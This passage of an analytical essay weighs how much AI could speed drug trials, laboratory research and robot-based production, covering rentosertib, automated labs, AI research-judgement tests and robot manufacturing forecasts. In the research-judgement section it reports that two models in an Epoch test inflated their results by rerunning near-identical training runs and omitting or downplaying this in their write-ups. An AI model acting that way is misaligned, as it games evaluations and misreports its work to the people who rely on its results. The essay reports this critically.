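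The length of trials determines how often researchers can learn from patients and try again. With one-year trials, they could do so several times in a decade. At today's pace, a drug that entered its first human trial when powerful AI arrived would reach the market just as Amodei's ten years ended. Medical science could advance by a century in that time without the new treatments yet reaching most patients.

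### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib is the most advanced test of how much time AI saves today. Insilico Medicine used AI to find its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in its Phase III trial had received a dose in September 2026. The company hopes for approval about four years later.

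The dates from 2028 onward are the company's plans, as reported by Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Company identifies the target |
| About 18 months later | Company chooses a candidate drug |
| April 2023 | Phase II begins in China |
| September 2026 | First patient in Phase III |
| November 2028 | Last patient joins |
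| December 2029 | First results |
| September 2030 | Approval |

The 18-month figure comes from *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's scientific paper on the drug, and is an improvement on the usual 2.5 to 4 years. But the whole process would still take almost 11 years. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, told reporters that after the early work "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even an AI that found the target and designed the drug in an afternoon would have saved only another 14 percent of the total time.

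In Phase III, 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Recruiting them should take 26 months, more than twice as long as the treatment, so better recruitment could save more time here than a faster design process. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company has already shortened testing by skipping Phase IIb, a larger mid-stage trial, and going straight to Phase III in China.

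This leaves a small Phase IIa trial as the basis for Phase III. In it, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo. The ranges of uncertainty reported by AJMC overlap considerably, running from 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea. *AI Meets IPF* notes that several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the past decade, and across medicine nearly half of Phase III drugs fail.

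### Diseases that take decades

Researchers can see a change in lung capacity in 12 weeks, and an antibiotic may show its effect within days. When results come this quickly, a fast AI could test a treatment, look at the result and try again many times in ten years. But Alzheimer's disease develops over several decades and ageing takes a lifetime, so a trial that waited for the final outcome would leave no time for a second attempt within the ten years of Amodei's forecast.

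Researchers get around this with surrogate measures, which are early signs that stand in for the outcome people care about. The amount of HIV in the blood is a good one, because drugs that keep it low also keep patients alive. A reliable surrogate can shorten a ten-year trial to a few months. Even an imperfect one can help researchers choose a dose or abandon a drug that clearly does nothing.

But a drug can improve the sign without improving the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When a large trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the drugs improved patients' heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

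Rentosertib has now improved a surrogate measure of ageing. *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that six "ageing clocks" all gave 43 patients a younger biological age after 12 weeks on the drug. The clocks are computer models that estimate age from proteins in the blood (Öz, 2026, *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*). All of the patients had a lung disease that involves inflammation and scarring, and the drug acts on both, so the clocks may have detected an improvement in the disease rather than slower ageing. Their agreement is weak evidence against this, because all six rely on blood proteins and could be wrong in the same way.

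To find out whether a younger clock reading means a longer life, researchers have to change the reading with a drug and then track deaths. This need not take decades if the volunteers are old. Suppose 10,000 people aged 70 join a trial, about 2 percent of those on placebo die each year, and the drug prevents a fifth of deaths. The trial would need about 630 deaths to detect that effect reliably, which would take roughly three and a half years. If the clocks predicted the result correctly, researchers could rely on them with more confidence in later trials of similar drugs.

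Amodei goes much further and suggests that life expectancy could double to about 150, since it almost doubled in the 20th century. He acknowledges that much of that gain came from saving children. Bloom and colleagues found that American life expectancy has risen by only 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so another century at that pace would add 18 years rather than 75. Amodei also concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without knowing it yet. A 70-year-old who started treatment on the first day would be only 80 after ten years.

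## What AI systems have achieved in real laboratories

AI already directs some of the laboratory work that comes before clinical trials. In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out with little human handling. This could shorten the laboratory stage, because robots can run more experiments per week and a good model should reduce the number needed.

### How an automated laboratory works

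Most automated laboratories repeat the same five steps.

1. A model receives a goal, a list of available materials and any earlier results, and proposes a batch of experiments.
2. Software checks that the equipment can carry out the proposal and turns it into instructions for each machine.
3. Robots measure out the materials, mix them, heat or incubate them, and move the samples between instruments.
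4. The instruments measure the outcome, and software sends the data back to the model.
5. The model analyses the data and chooses the next batch.

People set the goal, decide what to measure, prepare and load the materials, and repair whatever breaks. They usually also write the robots' basic procedures, so the model only fills in details such as which ingredients to mix and how much of each.

Two systems made this approach widely known in 2023. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described one of them, Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals and write code for a robot that dispenses liquids. It planned and ran two reactions that chemists had used for decades to join carbon atoms, and the intended products formed. People still carried the samples between machines.

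The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make compounds that calculations predicted would be stable but that, as far as its designers knew, nobody had made. Robots mixed and heated powders, an X-ray instrument examined the result, and software suggested a new recipe if the first ones failed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Initial recipes based on published ones produced 35 of the 41, and recipes revised after failed attempts produced the other six.

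*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the Berkeley team's X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. The Berkeley team replied that a person could analyse the data better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The laboratory did show that robots could make powders around the clock. It was weak at identifying what they had made, so faster robots would only have produced more doubtful identifications.

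### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

The most detailed recent test comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. In this method, technicians break open bacteria, collect the extract containing the bacteria's protein-making machinery, and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

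The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, and usually incubated for 20 hours. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next plates. Over six rounds it tried nearly 30,000 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

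| Round | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 designed mixtures without any example or data |
| 1 | 1,656 | It had the results of the previous round |
| 2 | 3,586 | People bought some of the extra ingredients it had suggested |
| 3 | 3,211 | It got internet access, analysis tools and the paper with the previous record, and people improved the DNA and the extract |
| 4 | 4,244 | Same approach as round 3 |
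| 5 | 7,809 | Software scored its reasoning against criteria from human experts |

The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27 percent more protein per litre. People measured this result by hand in small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen than it does on the robots' plates.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, the new reaction cost about $1,280 per litre, compared with $1,676 for the old record. Most of that difference comes from using less extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. But the laboratory's standard procedure set the amounts of both, and GPT-5 chose the other, cheaper ingredients. Its choices probably helped raise the yield, but the better extract and DNA that people supplied before round 3 may have helped too. The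 old record also came from another laboratory, and nobody gave human scientists or an ordinary optimization program the same robots for comparison.

GPT-5 did show useful knowledge of chemistry. Before it saw the paper reporting the record, it suggested several ingredients that proved important to that record, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one of them, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars.

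The new recipes may not work as well for other proteins. The team tried one recipe on 12 other proteins and detected nine, six of which were plentiful enough to show up in a standard laboratory test.

The six rounds took six months, though the last three took only two months in total. If all the plates in each round had incubated at the same time, the six incubations would have taken five days. The rest of the time presumably went on work such as buying ingredients, fixing procedures and running hundreds of plates through machines that other customers also used. A better model could not have saved much of that time without changes to how the laboratory was run.

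### How many experiments a good choice saves

Materials researchers have a standard way to make the missing comparison. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the automated laboratory needs. The enhancement factor is how much better the laboratory's result is than the reference method's after the same number of experiments. If a random search finds a good alloy after 120 attempts and the laboratory finds an equally good one after 20, the acceleration factor is 6.

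Six is also the median in the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, and the factor tends to be larger when there are more ingredients or settings to vary. That makes sense, because the number of combinations grows very quickly and a random search wastes a larger share of its attempts. However, the reference method is often random sampling, and a good chemist doesn't choose experiments at random, so the advantage over a skilled person is probably smaller.

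The acceleration factor also doesn't count the robots' speed. A laboratory that needs a sixth as many experiments and runs ten times as many per day would finish its search 60 times faster. But people decide what they want and which ingredients to vary before such a search starts, and the material still has to be made in bulk and tested for durability afterwards.

Newer laboratories test more complicated materials and collect more data. Ju Li's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a system called CRESt in *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (2025). Over three months, CRESt explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 tests in search of a fuel-cell catalyst. The best catalyst it found combined eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. This comparison is between two materials,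 so it provides little evidence of how much time the system saved.

*Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025) describes a system from Milad Abolhassani's group at North Carolina State University that keeps changing a reaction mixture as it flows through a tube and takes a reading every half second. Earlier autonomous laboratories waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it. The new system produced at least ten times as much data in the same time.

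### Protein design and the enzyme search

An AI can also do the thinking and leave the laboratory work to people. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules, with little human help after the first instructions. In laboratory tests, more than 20 percent of the two best models' designs worked. The rate varied from 90 percent for some targets to zero for others, where testing more designs of the same kind may waste money.

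Anthropic made a more ambitious claim on September 23, 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 genetic sequences, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. One of these, found in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to repeated DNA sequences like those in CRISPR.

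Anthropic had set up its own biology laboratory that spring to follow up such leads. People still do all the physical work there, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes. In early October, nobody knew yet what the enzyme system did. Biologists took about two decades to work out what CRISPR did, so finding a similar pattern may be a small part of the work.

Anthropic said that its scientists had given "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how independent the discovery was. He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude while using it (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people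 had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

If Anthropic is right, the agents independently found something that specialists had considered worth four years of study, which would be impressive even if the agents were not the first. If Mestre is right about the guidance, people made more of the choices than the announcement implies. Either way, comparing the agents' 21 hours with the Copenhagen team's four years would be misleading, because the team spent that time studying the enzymes as well as finding them, while the agents only found them.

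### Tests of research judgement

Neither the protein work nor the enzyme search compared an AI with human researchers on the same problem. Such comparisons are easier in AI research, where the experiments run on computers and a program can score the results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two experts tried each problem, without AI help in making these decisions, and their best attempt became the standard for that problem.

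The score works like the acceleration factor, but the reference is the best human expert instead of a random search. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so on average it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert to get equally good results. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight problems, and the 95 percent range is 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

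If the factor of 2.3 carried over to other sciences, it would cut the six years of waiting for experiments in the ten-year project to 2.6 years. But the TasteVal problems were unusually convenient, since scoring typically took under ten minutes and gave a clear answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never had to work without the scores. Still, researchers in most laboratories have to decide for themselves what counts as success, and the A-Lab's trouble began when software misread a measurement.

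Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, got a much less favourable result the same month. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their inventions with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Sol apparently got this far by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

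Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out.

The main difference between the two tests is that a researcher could make a lot of progress in TasteVal by adjusting and combining known methods, whereas Epoch asked for something new. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the AI submissions to TasteVal by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar pattern in agents that had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

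The human baselines also differed. The TasteVal experts had to produce something within 40 hours of chip time, whether or not they had a good idea. Epoch used a method that had worked well enough to publish, which leaves out the human attempts that failed. A randomly chosen human researcher might also have fallen well short of that method.

Using a separate coding agent in TasteVal probably explains little of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when another agent wrote the code and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference too small to distinguish the two setups. But in Epoch's test, models also had difficulty when they didn't need to come up with the idea. Newer models that seemed to remember the human method from training still didn't match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper.

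Models in both tests also did too little to rule out chance results. The strongest TasteVal experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In biology, where experiments are noisier and a repeat can take weeks, this could cancel much of the benefit of choosing experiments well.

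These results may go out of date quickly. On TasteVal, the efficiency of the best models, meaning how soon they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. A forecast of scientific progress needs both measures, and efficiency could keep rising for some time without any model inventing a new method.

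### The withdrawn study of a materials company

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper that seemed to show how AI affects research across a whole organization. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams at different times. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and the company supposedly made 17 percent more product prototypes. Well-known economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it.

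In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's removal from a public archive. The university cited privacy rules and did not explain what it had found. The paper's numbers should therefore not count as evidence in either direction, although older articles about AI and science still quote them.

The paper described a good study design. Random assignment would have separated the tool's effect from the effects of better scientists or bigger budgets, and counting patents and prototypes would have shown whether extra discoveries led to anything useful. Readers who praised the paper could not check the data because the company was anonymous. An AI company's report on its own laboratory calls for the same caution until outsiders can repeat the work.

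Even if the figures had been real, 44 percent more discoveries would be a 1.44-fold speed-up, far below the tenfold speed-up Amodei forecast. The genuine results include larger improvements, but only in single steps. Robots can run thousands of experiments in a few months. Software can choose experiments several times better than chance and, on some computer problems, about twice as well as an expert. Nobody has yet shown that a whole field of science is moving several times faster as a result.

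## Human workers directed by AI, and the first capable robots

If a superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow, billions of people could do physical work under its direction, but very few robots could. The first gains in production would therefore come from making better use of human workers. The AI would plan the work, follow it through cameras and tell each worker what to do next.

Forethought estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from more manual workers, as people who lose office jobs to AI move into factory and construction work. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down because all three factors are uncertain.

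### Better workers, more workers and better firms

The factor for better workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people doing the same, mostly manual, job. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. A worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, would produce 1.6 times as much. In another study, that figure is 1.9. A factor of 2 therefore requires AI to make the average worker slightly more productive than today's best workers. Some of the best workers' advantage comes from strength and years of practice, which advice can't quickly replace.

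Commenters on Forethought's essay disagreed about whether the factor is too low. David Manheim suggested that a few workers may be many times better than average, which would leave more room for improvement. Benjamin Todd replied that measured output usually follows a bell curve, with the clearest exceptions in elite knowledge work.

So far, field evidence on AI advice shows smaller gains. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support agents who used software that suggested replies. The agents solved about 15 percent more problems per hour. New agents gained the most and experienced ones very little, so the software narrowed the gap between workers, as Forethought expects. A superintelligent adviser would be far better than that software, but advice does little of the work in a physical job such as welding, unlike in customer support, where most of the job is composing replies.

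The number of extra manual workers depends on how many people now do other work. If 60 percent of a country's workers have manual jobs and everyone else joins them, the manual workforce grows by two-thirds. One commenter noted that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost an office job might prefer unemployment benefits to a factory job. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, is more hopeful in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He thinks people may well crowd into factories at first, because the prices of physical goods would rise and making them would pay better.

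Extra workers also need machines and tools. In a common textbook model, if the machines stay the same, output rises with the number of workers to the power of about 0.65. Two-thirds more workers would then produce 1.67^0.65, or about 1.4, times as much. This limit matters less where machines stand idle for part of the day. A workshop that runs one shift a day could add two more without buying more machines, but a steelworks that already runs day and night couldn't add any.

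The largest factor, 3 for better-run firms, compares an average firm with a firm two standard deviations above it. Three papers put that gap between 1.7 and 3.7. However, a firm can look productive for reasons that an AI could not copy, such as a good location, high prices or errors in the data. Binder estimated how much of the gap between American plants an AI could close. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread comes from management, research, information technology and workers' education, which AI could plausibly improve or replace. Closing that third would raise average output by roughly 12 to 15 percent. If AI could likewise close only a third of Forethought's gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 3 would fall to its cube root, about 1.4.

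An experiment in India found a similar gain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen textile plants several months of free management consulting. The consultants introduced routines such as recording defects and servicing machines before they broke down, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. These plants had been badly run, so well-run plants would probably gain less from the same advice. But a superintelligent AI should have more to offer than a few months of consulting.

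The factors also overlap because well-run firms tend to hire better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the improvement twice. The table compares Forethought's figures with more cautious ones based on the evidence above.

| Source of the gain | Forethought | Cautious | Assumption behind the cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.2 | The average worker improves by one standard deviation |
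| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.4 | A third of the gap closes |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 | The workforce grows by two-thirds, with the same machines |
| All three | 12 | 2.4 | |

The cautious total could be too low, because a superintelligent AI might organize work in ways that no firm has tried. Even a factor of 2.4 equals 29 years of growth at 3 percent a year, and it could arrive much sooner. But it would be a one-time gain, since factories could make more robots but not more people to direct.

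### From remote work to robots

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that capable robots would follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI that can do essentially every job a person can do remotely. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. Some remote jobs already involve physical work, such as flying drones or performing surgery through a robot. To do every remote job, an AI would need real-time control, spatial reasoning, a sense of how objects move and the ability to learn as it works. With those skills, it could learn to operate most machines, much as a person becomes passable at the controls within hours and proficient within months.

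If remote jobs include flying drones and performing surgery, an AI that can do all of them can, by definition, run machines. If they include only desk work, the argument relies on a prediction that skill at desk work carries over to controlling a robot arm.

Binder also examined how much of the work needs a body by sorting the tasks in jobs that an automated industrial economy would depend on, such as construction and machining. More than half of the tasks could be done remotely or would disappear. Another 6 percent involve operating machines such as cars and cranes. AI has already made progress here; for example, Waymo's driverless taxis run in more than ten American cities. A further 8 percent are visual inspection, which sensors could mostly take over. The remaining 33 percent require movement and manual dexterity. Half of this work is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest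 is maintenance and repair.

The best-known objection concerns touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on some 17,000 touch receptors in the skin of the hand, and that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous because their makers don't try to reproduce that sense. Binder accepts that robot hands are far worse than human ones but doubts that this matters much. People with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass without spilling it, and amputees farm, weld and work in construction using cable-operated prostheses with two rigid fingers.

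These examples show that many jobs don't require a normal hand. They are weaker evidence about speed, and the wearer of a cable-operated hook does feel some of the force through the shoulder. Some work is also hard to do without touch, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel or routing floppy cables through a machine. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that today's robot hardware has hard limits that even perfect software couldn't overcome. Binder guesses that the robots we could build today would fail at a few percent of tasks. He expects engineers to design around many of these, for example by giving new equipment plugs that a machine can align without touch sensing. Older equipment would still need people or early replacement.

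Reliability is a problem even for robots with good hands. If a job has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it finishes the job without an error only 82 percent of the time. Binder replies that occasional failures are acceptable as long as the AI notices and fixes them.

Robots also have no training data comparable to the enormous body of text that language models learned from. People have to steer a robot through a task many times to produce training examples, and Inference Magazine notes that testing a better robot algorithm takes expensive real-world trials. Binder thinks a fleet of robot arms or a simulator could supply much of the practice, because a grasp lasts only a second or two. Some skills may also be hard to record at all. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss such tacit knowledge while debating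 when AI will be able to run its own factories and mines without people. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Binder argues that office jobs also require a lot of tacit knowledge, so an AI that can do them must already be able to acquire it.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Until recently, language models could plan a robot's work but needed a specialized model to move the robot. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google made a language model into one of these specialized models by training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can choose the positions of a robot's gripper itself. An OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap arm and some brushes, and by the fifth attempt the model had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

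XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2 percent, according to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

The results vary greatly from task to task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, and made no mistakes when playing a toy piano or fitting parts from a conveyor onto a cart. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that, with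 real objects, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece in only 2 of 20. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that the model followed navigation instructions successfully 92 percent of the time but struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand. These results fit Brooks's view that hands are the hard part.

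The evidence on failures is worse for Binder's argument. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model worked with many kinds of robot, including arms, a wheeled machine and a humanoid. But it often had trouble telling whether it had physically succeeded or why it had failed, and it could not reliably recover from serious mistakes. A factory that relied on it would need people to catch its errors.

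General models are also slow. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds to work out one action, while a robot loading parts on a BMW production line has 37 seconds for the whole cycle. In simulated tests, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that the model typically took about nine or ten times as long as specialized ones. One remedy is to have the general model supervise while a small, fast model moves the robot. In one test that Huxiu describes, having Astra check a specialized model's proposed actions raised the success rate from 5.8 to 25.8 percent. *VICTR* (2026) similarly describes Astra as a capable planner and specialized models as better at carrying out the movements. In its pilot, Astra put a square on a peg in 20 percent of attempts and never completed a sorting task.

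Progress has sped up sharply since the first Astra model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. The odds of the best system beating a fixed older model used to double about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. The best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark. If the recent pace lasted another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten, compared with about one in four at the slower two-year pace. The nine-in-ten forecast rests on only three months of data, and most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart.

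Playground's data also partly test Binder's prediction. Across 21 language models, those that are better at coding are usually better with robots too, so some skill carries over from desk work. But GPT-6.2 Astra is much better with robots than its coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. Huxiu's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) cites a report by the bank Nomura that OpenAI has bought about 10 million hours of robotics data, equal to 5,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. AI companies may therefore be able to overcome the shortage of robotics data by spending money, though general intelligence alone has not yet been enough.

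### How quickly factories could make robots

Once robots are good enough, factories still have to build them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by Epoch AI, examines how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Sales of robotic arms, an older product, were about 570,000 a year and had taken eight years to double.

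Denain and Rivière first looked at how much sudden demand for weapons had sped up production in the past. US fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the yearly growth factor rose 2.2 times. For Soviet tanks it rose about 1.4 times. If humanoid production has reached 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is doubling every nine months, it is growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives yearly growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold, and production of roughly 9 to 34 million a year after three years. Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million.

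The need for factories and parts makes the top of that range hard to reach. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need floor space equal to about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They would also need about 40,000 workers to build the plants and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. AI-directed human labour could help most with these jobs, because most of them don't require advanced skills.

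The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type used in joints such as the thigh. A typical humanoid needs six, so this is enough for 500,000 robots a year, and the supply of a second type of reducer sets the same limit. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but reaching it would require robot makers to get every reducer in the world.

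Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030. But robots with more dexterous hands could each need at least three times as many reducers, so solving Brooks's problem with better hands would make this shortage worse.

The table gives their overall estimates if demand surges at the end of 2027.

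| Robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable per year by end of 2030 | Plausible per year by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

These estimates mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots, an effect that would matter only once many capable robots were at work. They also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. A superintelligent AI might find designs that need fewer reducers or get factories running sooner, so the figures could be too low if one exists. On the other hand, they assume that robots will be able to do most manual work by the end of 2027.

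Production has kept growing quickly since the study. Companies shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than Epoch AI had estimated for all of 2025 (Yu, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026). Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of them (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). The largest, AgiBot, shipped 9,700 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). By the end of September the year's total had passed 38,000, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research (cited in Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026).

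At the third quarter's pace, companies would ship about 64,000 humanoids a year. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, shipments would have to double about every ten months, which is slower than the recent trend. But Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the latest growth to robots that serve visitors in parks, shops and other public places. Demand for those robots is weak evidence that humanoids can do factory work.

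Even 10 million capable humanoids would add little to the world's labour at first. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week puts in as many hours as 4.2 people on a 40-hour week, so 10 million robots could replace about 42 million workers, or slightly more than 1 percent of the world's workforce.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

Demand for robots depends on how quickly they pay for themselves. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It saves $720 a day and pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A price of $30,000 is reasonable for a mass-produced robot. Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell the full-size Optimus for $20,000.

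The answer changes a great deal if the robot is slower than a person, often stands idle or costs money to run. The payback time in days is

P / (24 × u × (c × w − m))

P is the robot's price, u is the share of the time it works, c is its output per hour compared with a person's, w is the hourly cost of the labour it replaces and m is its running cost per hour. Running costs include electricity, repairs, computing and human supervision. The table uses a wage of $30 an hour.

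| Price | Share of time working | Output compared with a person | Running cost per hour | Payback time |
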